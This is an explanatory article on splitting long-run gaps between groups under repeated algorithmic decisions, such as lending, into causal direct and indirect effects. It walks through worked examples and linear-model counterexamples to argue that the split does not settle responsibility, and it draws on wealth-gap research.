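# Splitting a long-run gap between groups into direct and indirect causal paths, and why the split does not settle responsibility

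## What is being compared, and what makes the comparison causal?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people, such as groups that differ by race or sex. Much of the early work looked at a single round of decisions, such as who got a loan or a job. Later work also studies repeated decisions, where the results of one round change the population that faces the next. A small gap between two groups can then grow or shrink over the years. Some methods for explaining the gap use causal inference, the part of statistics that studies what would have happened if something had been different. They split the gap into a part that runs directly from group membership to the outcome and a part that runs through the groups' circumstances and the decisions made about them.

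### A lender that keeps deciding

The field's standard example is a lender. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses one with ten possible credit scores. *What Hides behind Unfairness?* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which worked out the split for repeated decisions, uses one with five. In the 2024 simulation, each of two groups has its own distribution of scores, and every round the lender sets a loan threshold for each group. A repaid loan shifts a fixed share of the borrower's group to a higher score, and a default shifts it to a lower one. The next round starts from the new scores.

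The sensitive attribute, Z, is group membership, with the value z0 for the disadvantaged group and z1 for the advantaged one. The state, S, is a group's situation at one step (here its spread of credit scores). The decision, A, is what the lender does at that step, and the reward, R, is the benefit the group then receives. A policy is the rule by which the lender chooses A from S, and possibly from Z. The environment is everything outside the lender's control. It consists of a reward rule, which produces R, and a transition rule, which produces the next state. Such a system is a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and decision. Deng and colleagues give each group its own process, with the same possible states and decisions, and then combine the processes into one by making Z an extra input to the environment's rules.

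The modeller chooses what counts as reward, and the choice matters. In the lending simulator of Deng and colleagues, the reward for a group is the interest earned on its loans minus the cost of its defaults. This is the lender's profit on the group, and calling it the group's well-being would need further argument. The idea makes most sense when R is something the group itself enjoys, such as the income that a loan makes possible.

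Rewards add up over time into the return, which is the present reward plus all future ones, each discounted by a factor gamma per step:

G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

Gamma is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less and the sum stays finite. With gamma at 0.9, a group that receives 10 every round has a return of 100, and a group that receives 6 every round has a return of 60. The well-being gap is the expected return with Z set to z1 minus the expected return with Z set to z0, which is 40 in this case.

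### Fair rounds, unfair decades

Making the lender fair in every round may not close the gap, because a fairness rule governs only the lender's decisions, while the gap also depends on how those decisions change people's scores. Suppose repayment adds 50 points to a score, default takes off 100, and rejection changes nothing. An applicant who repays with probability 0.6 then loses 10 points on average by getting the loan (0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10). A rule that requires equal approval rates can lead the lender to approve such people in the lower-scoring group, and the group's average score then falls.

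In another kind of failure, nobody's score drops but one group pulls ahead. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) trained software lenders on a simulated population of 12,000 men and 12,000 women, built from census income data. Borrowers who repay grow wealthier, wealthier groups apply more often, and past approvals encourage new applications. One lender had to satisfy equality of opportunity, which requires that creditworthy applicants from both groups be approved at the same rate. It met the rule early, reducing the difference in approval rates to 0.01. Yet the two groups' mean wealth ended about 1,087 units apart, compared with 1,181 under a lender that pursued profit alone, and the spread between runs makes those two gaps hard to distinguish. The men started out wealthier, so they applied more, and they received four times as many loans per person as the women.

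When Palit and colleagues penalised the wealth gap itself, it fell to 46.5, and the lender kept about two thirds of the maximum profit. I would not rely on the exact numbers, since they depend heavily on how the simulator links wealth to applications. Another decision-level rule, which favours whichever group has the lower approval rate among its creditworthy applicants, ended with an average gap of only 208, but the standard deviation over ten runs was above 1,300.

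Fairness in the short run doesn't have to backfire. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) repeat the warning that static rules can widen disparities, but prove that long-run gaps can shrink under what they call investment policies. These policies select people whose scores should rise on average, even where the lender expects to lose money at first. With the score changes above, an applicant who repays with probability 0.8 gains 20 points on average. If a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and a default costs 5, the same loan loses 0.2 on average. A patient lender makes the loan anyway and earns the money back later from better borrowers. The proofs need fairly strong assumptions, including that few of the people selected fail.

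The most recent work supports this conclusion. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, start from the finding that round-by-round fairness may fail over the whole period or harm the disadvantaged group. They then examine when a fairer policy is also better for the lender, once the policy's effects on the population are included. On US credit-score data, and with a lender that bears no cost for the people it rejects, policies that gave fairness only a small weight did worse than some fairer alternative on fairness, the lender's outcome or both, and better on neither. So a rule that applies only to the current round does not control whether the long-run gap grows or shrinks, and we can infer little about the gap's size or causes from knowing that a lender follows such a rule.

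### Equations, arrows and interventions

To ask what feeds a gap, one needs a model of what produces what. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, use the structural causal model, a formalism due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It consists of:

- the observed variables, such as Z, S, A and R;
- background variables, which stand for everything the model leaves out;
- one equation for each observed variable, which computes it from some of the other observed variables and its own background variable;
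- a probability distribution over the background variables.

The model's graph has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the equation for the second. An arrow allows for a direct influence, which may turn out to be zero. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim, because it rules out any direct influence.

Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with admissions figures from Berkeley, where men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. In their model, women apply to the sciences with probability 0.5 and men with probability 0.7. The chance of admission is 0.1 in the arts and humanities and 0.8 in the sciences, whatever the applicant's gender. The admission rate is then 0.45 for women and 0.59 for men, a 14-point gap, even though gender does not influence the admission decision itself. But a model in which both sexes choose departments alike and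 admissions staff add 0.14 to every man's chances also gives a 14-point gap, so the gap alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

In the lender's graph of a single step, Z has an arrow to S because the groups have different scores. Z also has an arrow to A if the policy uses group membership, say by setting two thresholds, and an arrow to R if the same loan at the same score benefits one group less, perhaps because customers avoid its shops. S has arrows to A and R, since scores affect both who gets a loan and what a loan is worth, and A has an arrow to R. S and A both have arrows to the next state, and Z may have one too, if repayment raises one group's score by less than the other's. Z can therefore affect R directly, through S, through A, or through S and then A.

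To set a variable Z by intervention, we replace its equation with a constant such as z1, leave every other equation and all the background variables unchanged, and solve again. The resulting reward is R(z1). This differs from looking up the rewards of people who belong to z1, because those people may differ from the rest in ways that Z did not cause. Plečko and Bareinboim grant that nobody literally sets a person's race or sex, and whether it makes sense to treat such attributes as causes is a separate dispute.

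A nested counterfactual combines two settings of Z. We first solve the model with Z set to z0, which gives the state S(z0) and the decision A(z0). We then solve the reward equation with Z set to z1, but keep that state and decision. This gives R(z1, S(z0), A(z0)), the reward that would follow if the reward rule treated the group as z1 while its scores and loans stayed as they are under z0. No experiment can measure this quantity directly, because nobody can observe the same group under both values of Z. Under suitable assumptions, we can still compute its average from data.

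### Total effect, direct effect and the rest

The definitions come from Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. Pearl took as a guideline a US court ruling of 1996 on job discrimination, which asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". Written for the lender, with E for the average over the background variables, the definitions are:

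- total effect = E[R(z1)] − E[R(z0)]
- natural direct effect = E[R(z1, S(z0), A(z0))] − E[R(z0)]
- indirect part = E[R(z1)] − E[R(z1, S(z0), A(z0))]

Three made-up averages are enough to see them at work.

| Z set to | S and A as they would be under | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| z0 | z0 | 6 |
| z1 | z0 | 7 |
| z1 | z1 | 10 |

The total effect is 10 − 6 = 4. The natural direct effect is 7 − 6 = 1, which is how much the disadvantaged group's mean reward would rise if its scores and loans stayed as they are but the reward rule treated the group as it would z1. The indirect part is 10 − 7 = 3, the further rise when the group's scores and loans also move to their z1 values. The two parts would add up to 4 with any number in place of 7, because that number cancels. Applying the same calculation at every step and discounting the results gives the split of the long-run gap.

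Pearl defines an indirect effect as the effect of changing the intermediate variables while Z stays at its starting value. He proves that the total effect equals the direct effect of going from z0 to z1 *minus* the indirect effect of going back from z1 to z0. In the table, going back takes the value from 10 to 7, so that indirect effect is −3 and the total effect is 1 − (−3) = 4. Deng and colleagues write their result in this form. In a linear model, reversing the direction only changes the sign of the indirect effect, so the total effect also equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect of going from z0 to z1. In other models, that sum can differ from the total effect.

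The word "natural" distinguishes this method from a cruder one that holds the intermediate variables at one fixed level for everybody. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. Without the drug, the patient would take no aspirin, and at that level of aspirin the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If the patient is prescribed aspirin regardless, the drug works. Similarly, one can ask how a lender's reward rule affects the disadvantaged group at the scores and loans it would actually have, or at a score and loan size picked by the analyst. The natural direct effect is the effect at the actual scores and loans, so it suits an account of a gap that already exists.

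### When the observed gap is the causal one

In observational data, an analyst can directly measure only the observed gap, which is the mean reward of people in z1 minus the mean reward of people in z0. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that this gap equals the total effect plus a spurious part, which comes from common causes of Z and the outcome. If there are no common causes, as Deng and colleagues assume, the spurious part is zero and the observed gap equals the total effect.

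Suppose living in a booming region adds 2 to anyone's reward, and 80% of z1 live there but only 30% of z0. If the total effect apart from region is 4, the observed gap is 4 + 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 5. Whether the extra 1 is spurious depends on how the groups came to live where they do. It is spurious if some older event shaped both the make-up of the groups and the fortunes of the region. But if membership in z0 kept people out of the region, then region is one of the channels through which Z acts, so it belongs in S and the total effect is 5.

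For some attributes, a common cause is easy to name. *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026) uses attention-deficit diagnoses as an example. If diagnosis rates vary with a family's social and economic position, and that position independently affects school results, diagnosed and undiagnosed students will have different results even if the diagnosis has no effect. A common cause is harder to name for race and sex because little that happens in a person's life can cause them, but they may still be associated with other traits in the population under study. For COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, Plečko and Bareinboim draw a graph in which race is associated with age and gender through shared background factors. Non-White people in the Florida data were 9 percentage points more likely to get a high-risk label, and some of that gap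 may come from differences in age and gender between the groups.

How much hangs on such choices is plain from Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, who analysed the effect of gender on income in one census dataset under two different graphs. With education as the common cause and working hours as the channel, women were about 19 percentage points likelier to have a low income, and the direct effect made up about 16 of those points. With household relationship and native country as common causes, and working hours and occupation as channels, the gap was about 17 points, of which 97% was spurious. (The raw gap involves no causal assumptions, so the small difference between 19 and 17 presumably comes from how they prepared the data.)

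The second graph is hard to accept because it treats household relationship as a common cause, and a common cause must not be something that the attribute itself influences. The household relationship variable records, among other things, whether someone is a husband or a wife, which depends on the person's sex. Education in the first graph arguably fails the same test. If household relationship were treated as a channel instead, most of the "spurious" 17 points would count as an effect of gender, even though the data would be the same.

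## How is a long-run gap split into a direct and an indirect part?

If nothing causes both group membership (Z) and the outcome, the whole gap is an effect of Z, and the next step is to find which causal arrows carry it. Many methods for long-term fairness skip this step. *MAFE* (2025), a paper on simulated environments with several decision-makers, reviews methods that reduce gaps over time without analysing their source, and cites Deng and colleagues for tracing it. They turn the long-run gap into one gap per round, then split each round's gap into a direct and an indirect part.

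### One gap per round

The return is a weighted sum of rewards, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. With Z set to z, which can be z0 or z1, the expected return is therefore

E[G_t(z)] = E[R_t(z)] + γE[R_{t+1}(z)] + γ²E[R_{t+2}(z)] + …

Subtracting the z0 version from the z1 version, and collecting the terms that belong to the same round, gives Lemma 1 of Deng and colleagues:

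E[G_t(z1)] − E[G_t(z0)] = Σ γ^k (E[R_{t+k}(z1)] − E[R_{t+k}(z0)]), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Each bracket is the reward gap in one round. Suppose z1 receives 4 more than z0 in the first round, 3 more in the second, 2 more in the third and nothing extra after that. With gamma at 0.9, the well-being gap is 4 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 2 = 8.32.

Setting Z to z1 here means that the group has been z1 all along, not just in round t+k, so the scores it brings into that round already reflect the loans and repayments of earlier rounds.

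The lemma works only because the return is a sum of rewards. Deng and colleagues mention another measure of long-run well-being, proposed by Xu and colleagues in 2023, which divides a group's total supply over time by its total demand (for example, loans granted divided by loans sought). This ratio can't be broken down the same way, because each round's weight depends on the demand in all the other rounds.

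### One mixed term

Each round's reward gap now splits in the same way as the single-step gap in the previous section. Write M for the average of the nested counterfactual, E[R(z1, S(z0), A(z0))], in which only the reward rule treats the group as z1. Adding and subtracting M gives

E[R(z1)] − E[R(z0)] = (M − E[R(z0)]) + (E[R(z1)] − M)

The first bracket is the natural direct effect and the second is the indirect part. Deng and colleagues write them as NDE_{z0,z1}(R) and −NIE_{z1,z0}(R).

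The reversed subscripts and the minus sign follow Pearl, who measures this indirect effect for the change from z1 back to z0. That change usually lowers the group's outcome, so the minus sign turns a negative number into a positive contribution to the gap.

Direct and indirect effects measured in the same direction may not add up to the total effect. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018), which had already split the gap in a single decision into direct and indirect parts, shows this with a simulation. Changing only the group label shifted the probability of the outcome by about −0.80, and so did changing only the intermediate variables. Changing both shifted it by −0.006, because the second change undid the first. The two separate effects add up to about −1.6, but a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

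Putting the split into Lemma 1 gives Theorem 1 of Deng and colleagues:

well-being gap = Σ γ^k (NDE_{z0,z1}(R) − NIE_{z1,z0}(R)), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The theorem holds for a reward rule of any shape, linear or not, because the proof only adds and subtracts a term.

Deng and colleagues interpret the direct effect as what the disadvantaged group would gain without direct discrimination in the reward rule, and the indirect effect as what it loses to "indirect discrimination". The second label is too strong for what the formula measures, because the indirect part counts every difference in scores or loans that affects the reward, whether or not anyone's discrimination caused it.

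### Which paths belong to which part

The lender's graph has four routes from Z to the reward, and only the arrow Z → R is direct. The other three, Z → S → R, Z → A → R and Z → S → A → R, make up the indirect part. The last route can operate even when the lender sets one threshold for everybody, because fewer people in the lower-scoring group reach it.

Deng and colleagues use the arrow from Z to S to represent both the immediate influence of Z on the present state and everything that reached the state through earlier states and decisions. "Direct" in this split means direct within a single round's reward, so an effect that runs through the state is indirect. If the lender turned a group down five rounds ago and its scores have lagged ever since, the refusal counts as indirect because it affects today's reward through today's scores. A transition rule under which repayment raises one group's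 scores by less is part of the environment and depends directly on Z, but its effect on later rewards is also indirect because it runs through the state.

Lemma 2 connects the two effects to the graph. If the natural direct effect is not zero, the graph has an arrow from Z to R. If the indirect effect is not zero, the graph has at least one indirect path. The proof shows that if the path is missing, the effect is zero. Without an arrow from Z to R, the reward at a given score and loan is the same for both groups, so M equals E[R(z0)] and the direct effect is zero.

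For the indirect effect, Deng and colleagues argue in their appendix that without indirect paths the reward depends on Z alone. That does not follow, because the reward could still depend on scores that do not differ between the groups. The lemma still holds. If Z influences neither scores nor loans, they are the same under z0 and z1, and M equals E[R(z1)]. More generally, any input that Z influences cannot influence the reward, because that would create an indirect path.

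Plečko and Bareinboim call a measure with this property admissible, and prove that the same two effects are admissible in one-off decisions. Because the direct effect is admissible, an analyst who trusts the rest of the graph and finds a direct effect clearly different from zero can conclude that the reward rule uses group membership. Deng and colleagues later build their test of the environment's fairness on this inference.

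The natural direct effect can be zero even when a company uses gender in every hiring decision. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a startup where the chance of being hired depends on gender, age and having a PhD. Averaged over education, the company hires 25% of younger men and 5% of younger women, but 5% of older men and 25% of older women. Half the applicants are young, so the two 20-point differences cancel and the natural direct effect of gender is exactly zero. More data would not change this, but looking at younger and older applicants separately would reveal the differences.

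A lender's reward rule can also treat two groups differently and still have a direct effect of zero, because the differences cancel. Suppose z1 gets 2 more than z0 from a loan at a low score and 2 less at a high score. If half of z0 has low scores and half has high scores, the direct effect is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. The direct effect can also be zero without any cancellation, as with Pearl's patient who takes no aspirin. This happens when the rule treats the groups differently only in situations that z0 never reaches, such as when it gives z0 less only on large loans and nobody in z0 gets one.

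Indirect paths can also cancel each other out. Lower scores might reduce group z0's outcome by 2 per round, while a lower threshold for z0 raises it by 2. The indirect part is then zero, even though the groups' scores still differ and the lender still applies different thresholds to them.

### A reward on an S-shaped curve

The first experiment of Deng and colleagues, from 2024, is a calculation on a small model. The reward is either 1 or 0, and the probability of getting 1 is

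L(w0 + w1·z + w2·s + w3·a), where L(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

L is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat near 0 and 1. The intercept w0 sets how likely the reward is to begin with, and the weights w1, w2 and w3 set how much group membership, state and decision each add. Z is 0 for z0 and 1 for z1. The state and the decision are also close to 0 under z0 and close to 1 under z1, with very little noise. The two parts then have simple formulas:

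- direct = L(w0 + w1) − L(w0)
- indirect = L(w0 + w1 + w2 + w3) − L(w0 + w1)

Deng and colleagues adapted their model from Zhang and Bareinboim's 2018 model but dropped its common cause of group membership and outcome. In the 2018 model, with the threshold at 0, the observed gap was 0.352, and removing the spurious part created by that common cause left only 0.121.

They set all three weights to 0.1 in one run and to 3.0 in another, and varied the intercept from −2.5 to 2.5. With weights of 3 and an intercept of −2.5, a group that is z0 throughout gets the reward with probability L(−2.5) = 0.076. Changing only the label in the reward rule raises this to L(0.5) = 0.622, so the direct effect is 0.547 (calculated from unrounded probabilities). Changing the state and the decision as well raises it to L(6.5) = 0.998, so the indirect effect is 0.376 and the total is 0.923. The formulas give the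 following values at the ends and the middle of the range.

| Each weight | Intercept | Direct | Indirect | Total | Direct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.5 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.049 | 0.074 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.019 | 36% |
| 3.0 | −2.5 | 0.547 | 0.376 | 0.923 | 59% |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.453 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 91% |
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.072 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 95% |

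When the weights are small, the model uses only a short, nearly straight piece of the curve. Group membership has one of three equal weights, so the direct effect is about a third of the gap. When the weights are large, the direct effect is most of the gap, even though the three weights are still equal. At an intercept of 0, changing the group label alone raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.95. Because the split counts the direct effect first, state and decision together can add at most 0.05.

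Deng and colleagues note that the two parts add up to the total in both runs, which the algebra guarantees. They also take the large direct effect in the second run as a sign that the inequality comes mainly from the environment. This conclusion is fragile. With the same weights, lowering the intercept from −2.5 to −3, just outside the plotted range, gives a direct effect of 0.453 and an indirect part of 0.498. And an analyst who held the state and decision at their z1 values when measuring the direct effect would split the same gap differently.

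If the gap is the same in every round and gamma is 0.9, the discounts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to 10, so the long-run gap is 10 times the gap in one round. In the worked case, the long-run well-being gap is 9.23, of which 5.47 is direct and 3.76 is indirect.

### The missing time index

That calculation depends on the reward gap being the same in every round. Lemma 1 has a separate reward gap for each round, with the index t+k, but Theorem 1 drops the index and has plain R in the bracket. This could be shorthand, since Deng and colleagues say they omit the subscript when the context is clear. But in the last line of their proof, they say they drop it because "the reward function is time-invariant", and the theorem has the same form in the version published at IJCAI, a major AI conference. Read literally, the theorem has one constant in the bracket, and the well-being gap is always that constant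 divided by 1 − γ.

A constant reward rule does not make the direct effect constant. Pearl showed that, in simple models like this one, the natural direct effect is a weighted average. For the lender in round t it is

Σ (E[R | z1, s, a] − E[R | z0, s, a]) × P(S_t = s, A_t = a | z0), summed over all states s and decisions a

The bracketed term is how much more z1 gets than z0 at the same score and decision. A fixed reward rule keeps this difference fixed. The weights are the shares of z0 that have each score and receive each decision in round t, and they change whenever loans and defaults change the scores. In the earlier example, z1 gets 2 more at low scores and 2 less at high ones, so the direct effect is zero while half of z0 has low scores. If defaults raise that share to 70%, the direct effect becomes 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, even though the reward rule has not changed.

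The logistic model shows how much this can matter over time. With the weights still at 3 and the intercept at −2.5, suppose z0's state catches up with z1's after the first round but the decisions don't change. From then on, z0 gets the reward with probability L(0.5) = 0.622 instead of 0.076.

| | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.547 | 0.376 | 0.923 |
| Each later round | 0.348 | 0.028 | 0.376 |
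| Discounted sum, gamma 0.9 | 3.68 | 0.63 | 4.31 |

Someone who measured the first round and applied Theorem 1 literally would report a gap of 9.23, more than twice the true gap, and a direct share of 59%, when the true share is 85%.

The literal reading is right in some cases, such as when the system has settled down and each group's mix of scores and decisions stays the same from round to round. The direct effect is also constant if the reward rule gives z1 the same bonus at every score and for every decision, but the indirect part can still change as the groups' scores move.

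The repair is easy, since Lemma 1 already has the index. Each round gets its own direct effect and its own indirect part, and the discounted sum runs over those:

well-being gap at step t = Σ γ^k (NDE_{z0,z1}(R_{t+k}) − NIE_{z1,z0}(R_{t+k})), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

To get a single direct effect for the whole period, an analyst must first average the weights over time, with round t+k counted in proportion to γ^k. Pooling the data from all rounds gives a different answer because it counts late rounds as heavily as early ones. In the example above, pooling 100 rounds would give a long-run direct effect of 3.50 instead of 3.68. The error is small here because only the first round differs from the rest. It would be larger if z0 took many rounds to catch up.

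Other papers on related problems account for how states change over time. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares two policies for sending phone notifications to medical interns, with the interns' mood as the reward. It defines every part of the difference separately for each step, using the distribution of states at that step, and averages over time only at the end. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) splits a long-run gap between groups by the effects of the policy instead of the effects of group membership. It computes each group's long-run gain recursively, as the gain from one step plus the expected gain from the next state, so changes in the groups' states enter the calculation at every step.

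## Why does a nonzero indirect effect not show where the gap comes from?

Even with the right time index, a large indirect effect is consistent with very different histories. Soon after presenting the split, Deng and colleagues warn that the inequality from the environment and the inequality from decisions are "still coupled together" in the indirect effect, which therefore cannot settle how to divide responsibility between them. They state this without proof, but a small linear model proves it. The model also shows that the indirect effect includes the gap the groups already had when the analysis began.

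### A linear model of the lender

Let Z be 0 for z0 and 1 for z1. In every round,

- next S = ρS + bA + dZ
- A = kS + hZ
- R = rS + mA + cZ

plus random noise in each equation that averages zero for both groups. For the lender, S is a borrower's credit score, A is the amount lent and R is the income that follows.

In the first equation, ρ is the share of a score that carries over to the next round, b is the effect of a loan on the next score, and d is a bonus that the transition rule gives to z1. In the lender's policy, k is how strongly lending responds to the score, and h is the extra amount that z1 gets at the same score. In the reward rule, r and m are the values of a score and a loan, and c is a bonus for z1. The effect b can be positive or negative. Valdrighi and colleagues give the examples of a loan that pays for training and leads to a raise, and a loan that turns into burdensome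 debt.

Write Δ for the state gap, which is the average score of z1 minus that of z0. The policy turns it into a decision gap of kΔ + h. Substituting both into the reward equation gives a reward gap of c + mh + (r + mk)Δ. Changing only the group label in the reward equation adds c at any score and any loan, so the direct effect is c. The rest follows:

- indirect part = mh + (r + mk)Δ
- next state gap = (ρ + bk)Δ + bh + d

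The indirect part contains the lender's favouritism, h, and a state gap. The formula does not show where the state gap comes from. It can come from the past, the transition rule or the lender's earlier decisions. The policy therefore enters twice, through present decisions and through the earlier decisions that produced the present state. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* also makes this point.

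### Three worlds with the same split

In the examples below, r, m, k and c are 1, and b is 0, which means loans do not affect later scores. The indirect part is then h + 2Δ, and the next state gap is ρΔ + d. Both h and d are zero unless stated otherwise.

- In World A, z1 starts 2 points ahead and scores carry over in full (ρ = 1). Neither the lender nor the transition rule uses group membership.
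- In World B, the groups start level and scores carry over in full, but the lender gives z1 4 more at the same score (h = 4).
- In World C, z1 starts 2 points ahead and scores do not carry over at all (ρ = 0), but the transition rule gives z1 2 new points every round (d = 2).

| | State gap | Decision gap | Direct effect | Indirect part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| World B | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
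| World C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

These numbers stay the same in every round. With gamma at 0.5 the discounts add up to 2, so all three worlds have a direct total of 2, an indirect total of 8 and a well-being gap of 10. But the worlds respond differently to the same remedy. The next table gives the indirect total after each of three changes.

| Change | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender ignores group membership (h = 0) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
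| Someone equalises the scores once, at the start | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| The transition rule ignores group membership (d = 0) | 8 | 8 | 4 |

A ban on group-specific lending ends the indirect part in World B and has no effect in the other two. Equalising scores ends it permanently in World A but for only one round in World C, where the transition rule then recreates the gap. Removing d from World C leaves the first round's indirect part of 4 and eliminates it in later rounds. In World C, both remedies leave 4 only because gamma is 0.5, which makes the first round count as much as all later rounds together. With gamma at 0.9, the indirect total is 40, and equalising scores leaves 36 of it while removing d leaves 4.

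An analyst who also looked at the scores would recognise World B, where there is no state gap. Worlds A and C are harder to tell apart because they have the same average scores, loans and rewards in every round. They are also the two ends of a range, since any ρ and d with 2ρ + d = 2 keep the gap at 2. To separate them, the analyst has to follow individual borrowers. If a borrower from each group has the same score today, then on average the two will have the same score next round in World A, while in World C the one from z1 will be 2 points ahead. The noise in the model makes this comparison possible because it produces borrowers from both groups with the same score.

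Statisticians studying accidents had the same problem, as James Heckman recounts in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981). People who have had one accident are more likely to have another. The first accident may have changed them (as in World A, where the past itself persists), or they may have been accident-prone all along (as in World C, where a lasting difference keeps producing the same result). Early researchers tried and failed to tell which explanation was right from the distribution of accident counts at one time. Bates and Neyman showed in 1951 that answering the question requires each person's history.

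### The racial wealth gap as a test case

Economists disagree about where the Black-white wealth gap in the United States falls between Worlds A and C. Wealth is the state here, and they disagree about how much of today's gap is left over from slavery and how much later conditions have recreated.

Derenoncourt, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Wealth of Two Nations*, assembled a continuous series from 1860 to 2020. White wealth per person was nearly 60 times Black wealth at the start, 10 times in 1920, 7 times in the 1950s and about 6 times at the end. They then simulated what would have happened if both groups had had the same savings rates and the same rates of capital gain since Emancipation. The ratio today would still be 3 to 1, mainly because the starting gap was so large. That is a strong element of World A. But the actual ratio is twice as high, so unequal conditions after Emancipation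 must matter too. (Equal conditions in this simulation means equal rates of saving and capital gain, so a gap in incomes could also contribute to the 3 to 1.)

Aliprantis, Carroll and Young (2026), in *The Dynamics of the Racial Wealth Gap*, find something closer to World C. In their model, a one-time transfer gives Black and white households the same distribution of wealth, but the earnings gap of about 40% remains. That earnings gap, which acts as d, brings back half of the original wealth gap after 30 years and all of it after roughly a century.

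In the linear model, a gap that regrows halfway in 30 years implies a ρ of about 0.977 per year. With the same ρ, an inherited gap would halve in 30 years once the earnings gap had closed. But in the model of Aliprantis and colleagues, if earnings become equal at once, the gap between the median households falls below 15% within 50 years, while the gap among the richest 1% takes 172 years to halve. The average gap also closes slowly, because so much wealth is at the top. A single ρ therefore can't describe how long an inherited gap lasts, since that depends on which part of the distribution one measures.

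The importance of the starting gap is disputed. Marein (2026), in *Do past wealth gaps explain modern inequality?*, compares it with the experience of European immigrants, who arrived in the United States with few assets. By the late 20th century, their descendants had as much wealth as white ethnic groups that had come earlier. Marein argues that the arrival of these 30 million immigrants makes it hard to infer the causes of the racial gap from national totals. The comparison shows that a large starting gap can disappear within a few generations. It is weaker evidence on how fast a gap fades under *equal* conditions, since Marein attributes the catch-up mostly to the immigrants' income growth and plausibly higher savings rates. In the linear model, they may have had a d in their favour.

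In both wealth-gap models, redistribution has only a temporary effect if the conditions that produce unequal wealth stay in place. An analyst could not have learned that from the size of an indirect effect.

### Neutral rules, lasting gaps and luck

The inherited gap in World A lasts forever only if ρ is exactly 1, and at 0.99 it would eventually fade. Nonlinear models can sustain a gap without such an exact value. *Wealth Dynamics Over Generations* (2022) studies a university whose admissions can depend partly on wealth. If the university gives wealth no weight, a population's average wealth can settle at only one level, so a starting gap between two populations disappears. If wealth counts, there can be two stable levels, and a poorer population can stay at the lower one while a richer population stays at the higher one, even though both face the same rules throughout.

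Even a gap that fades can take a very long time to do so. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2025) models a college that has room for a fixed share of the population and admits "high types" first. Those who attend become or remain high types with probability p, and the next generation starts from the resulting mix. With the same rules for both groups, the gap in their shares of high types shrinks to zero on average from any starting point. If the college has room for 30% of people and p is 0.9, the model's equations imply that, near the balanced state, the gap shrinks by about 14% per generation and halves in about five generations. If p is 0.99, it shrinks by only about 1.4% per generation and takes about 48 generations to halve. The more college matters, the longer an old advantage lasts, even though none of the model's rules use group membership.

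Pokharel and colleagues then give people who miss out on college a slightly better chance of becoming high types if their own group is ahead, perhaps because they know more successful people. With 30% capacity and p at 0.9, an advantage of 3 percentage points is enough to make the gap permanent. At 15 points or more, the trailing group ends up with no high types.

This happens even if the groups start out identical, because chance will put one of them ahead. At the start, each group is equally likely to get ahead, so the *expected* gap and the total effect of Z are both zero. But in any actual history, one group ends up permanently behind, and an analyst who begins after the groups have separated will record this result of chance as an inherited state gap. Chance alone matters little in large populations, but Pokharel and colleagues point out that it can matter a great deal in small settings,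 such as promotions within a firm or fellowships with a handful of places.

### When the policy and the transition rule work together

In the three worlds, b is 0 and each world has its own cause, which keeps the sources as separate as possible. More often, the environment and the lender each contribute to the gap through the other.

Since the split counts whatever runs through the state as indirect, a biased transition rule can produce the entire indirect part. Suppose the groups start level, and the lender and the reward rule both ignore group membership (c = 0 in the reward rule), but the transition rule gives z1 one extra point per round. With ρ at 0.5, b at 0, and r, m and k at 1, the state gap is 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. The indirect part is twice as large and approaches 4, while the direct effect is zero in every round. So a gap that comes entirely from bias in the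 environment is entirely indirect. Anyone who took "direct" to mean the environment and "indirect" to mean the decisions would blame the lender for all of it. Half of the indirect part passes through the loans, because the lender gives more to people with higher scores, but the lender is responding to a difference that the transition rule produced.

The effects of the policy and the transition rule can also multiply each other. Suppose ρ = b = 0.5, k = 1, h = d = 0, and the inherited gap is 2. Half of the gap, 1 point, carries over by itself. The higher-scoring group also gets 2 more in loans, which add 0.5 × 2 = 1 point to the next gap, so the gap stays at 2 in every round. If lending did not respond to scores (k = 0), or if loans did not affect later scores (b = 0), the gap would halve every round. The product bk keeps the gap from shrinking, and it depends on both the lender's policy and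 the environment.

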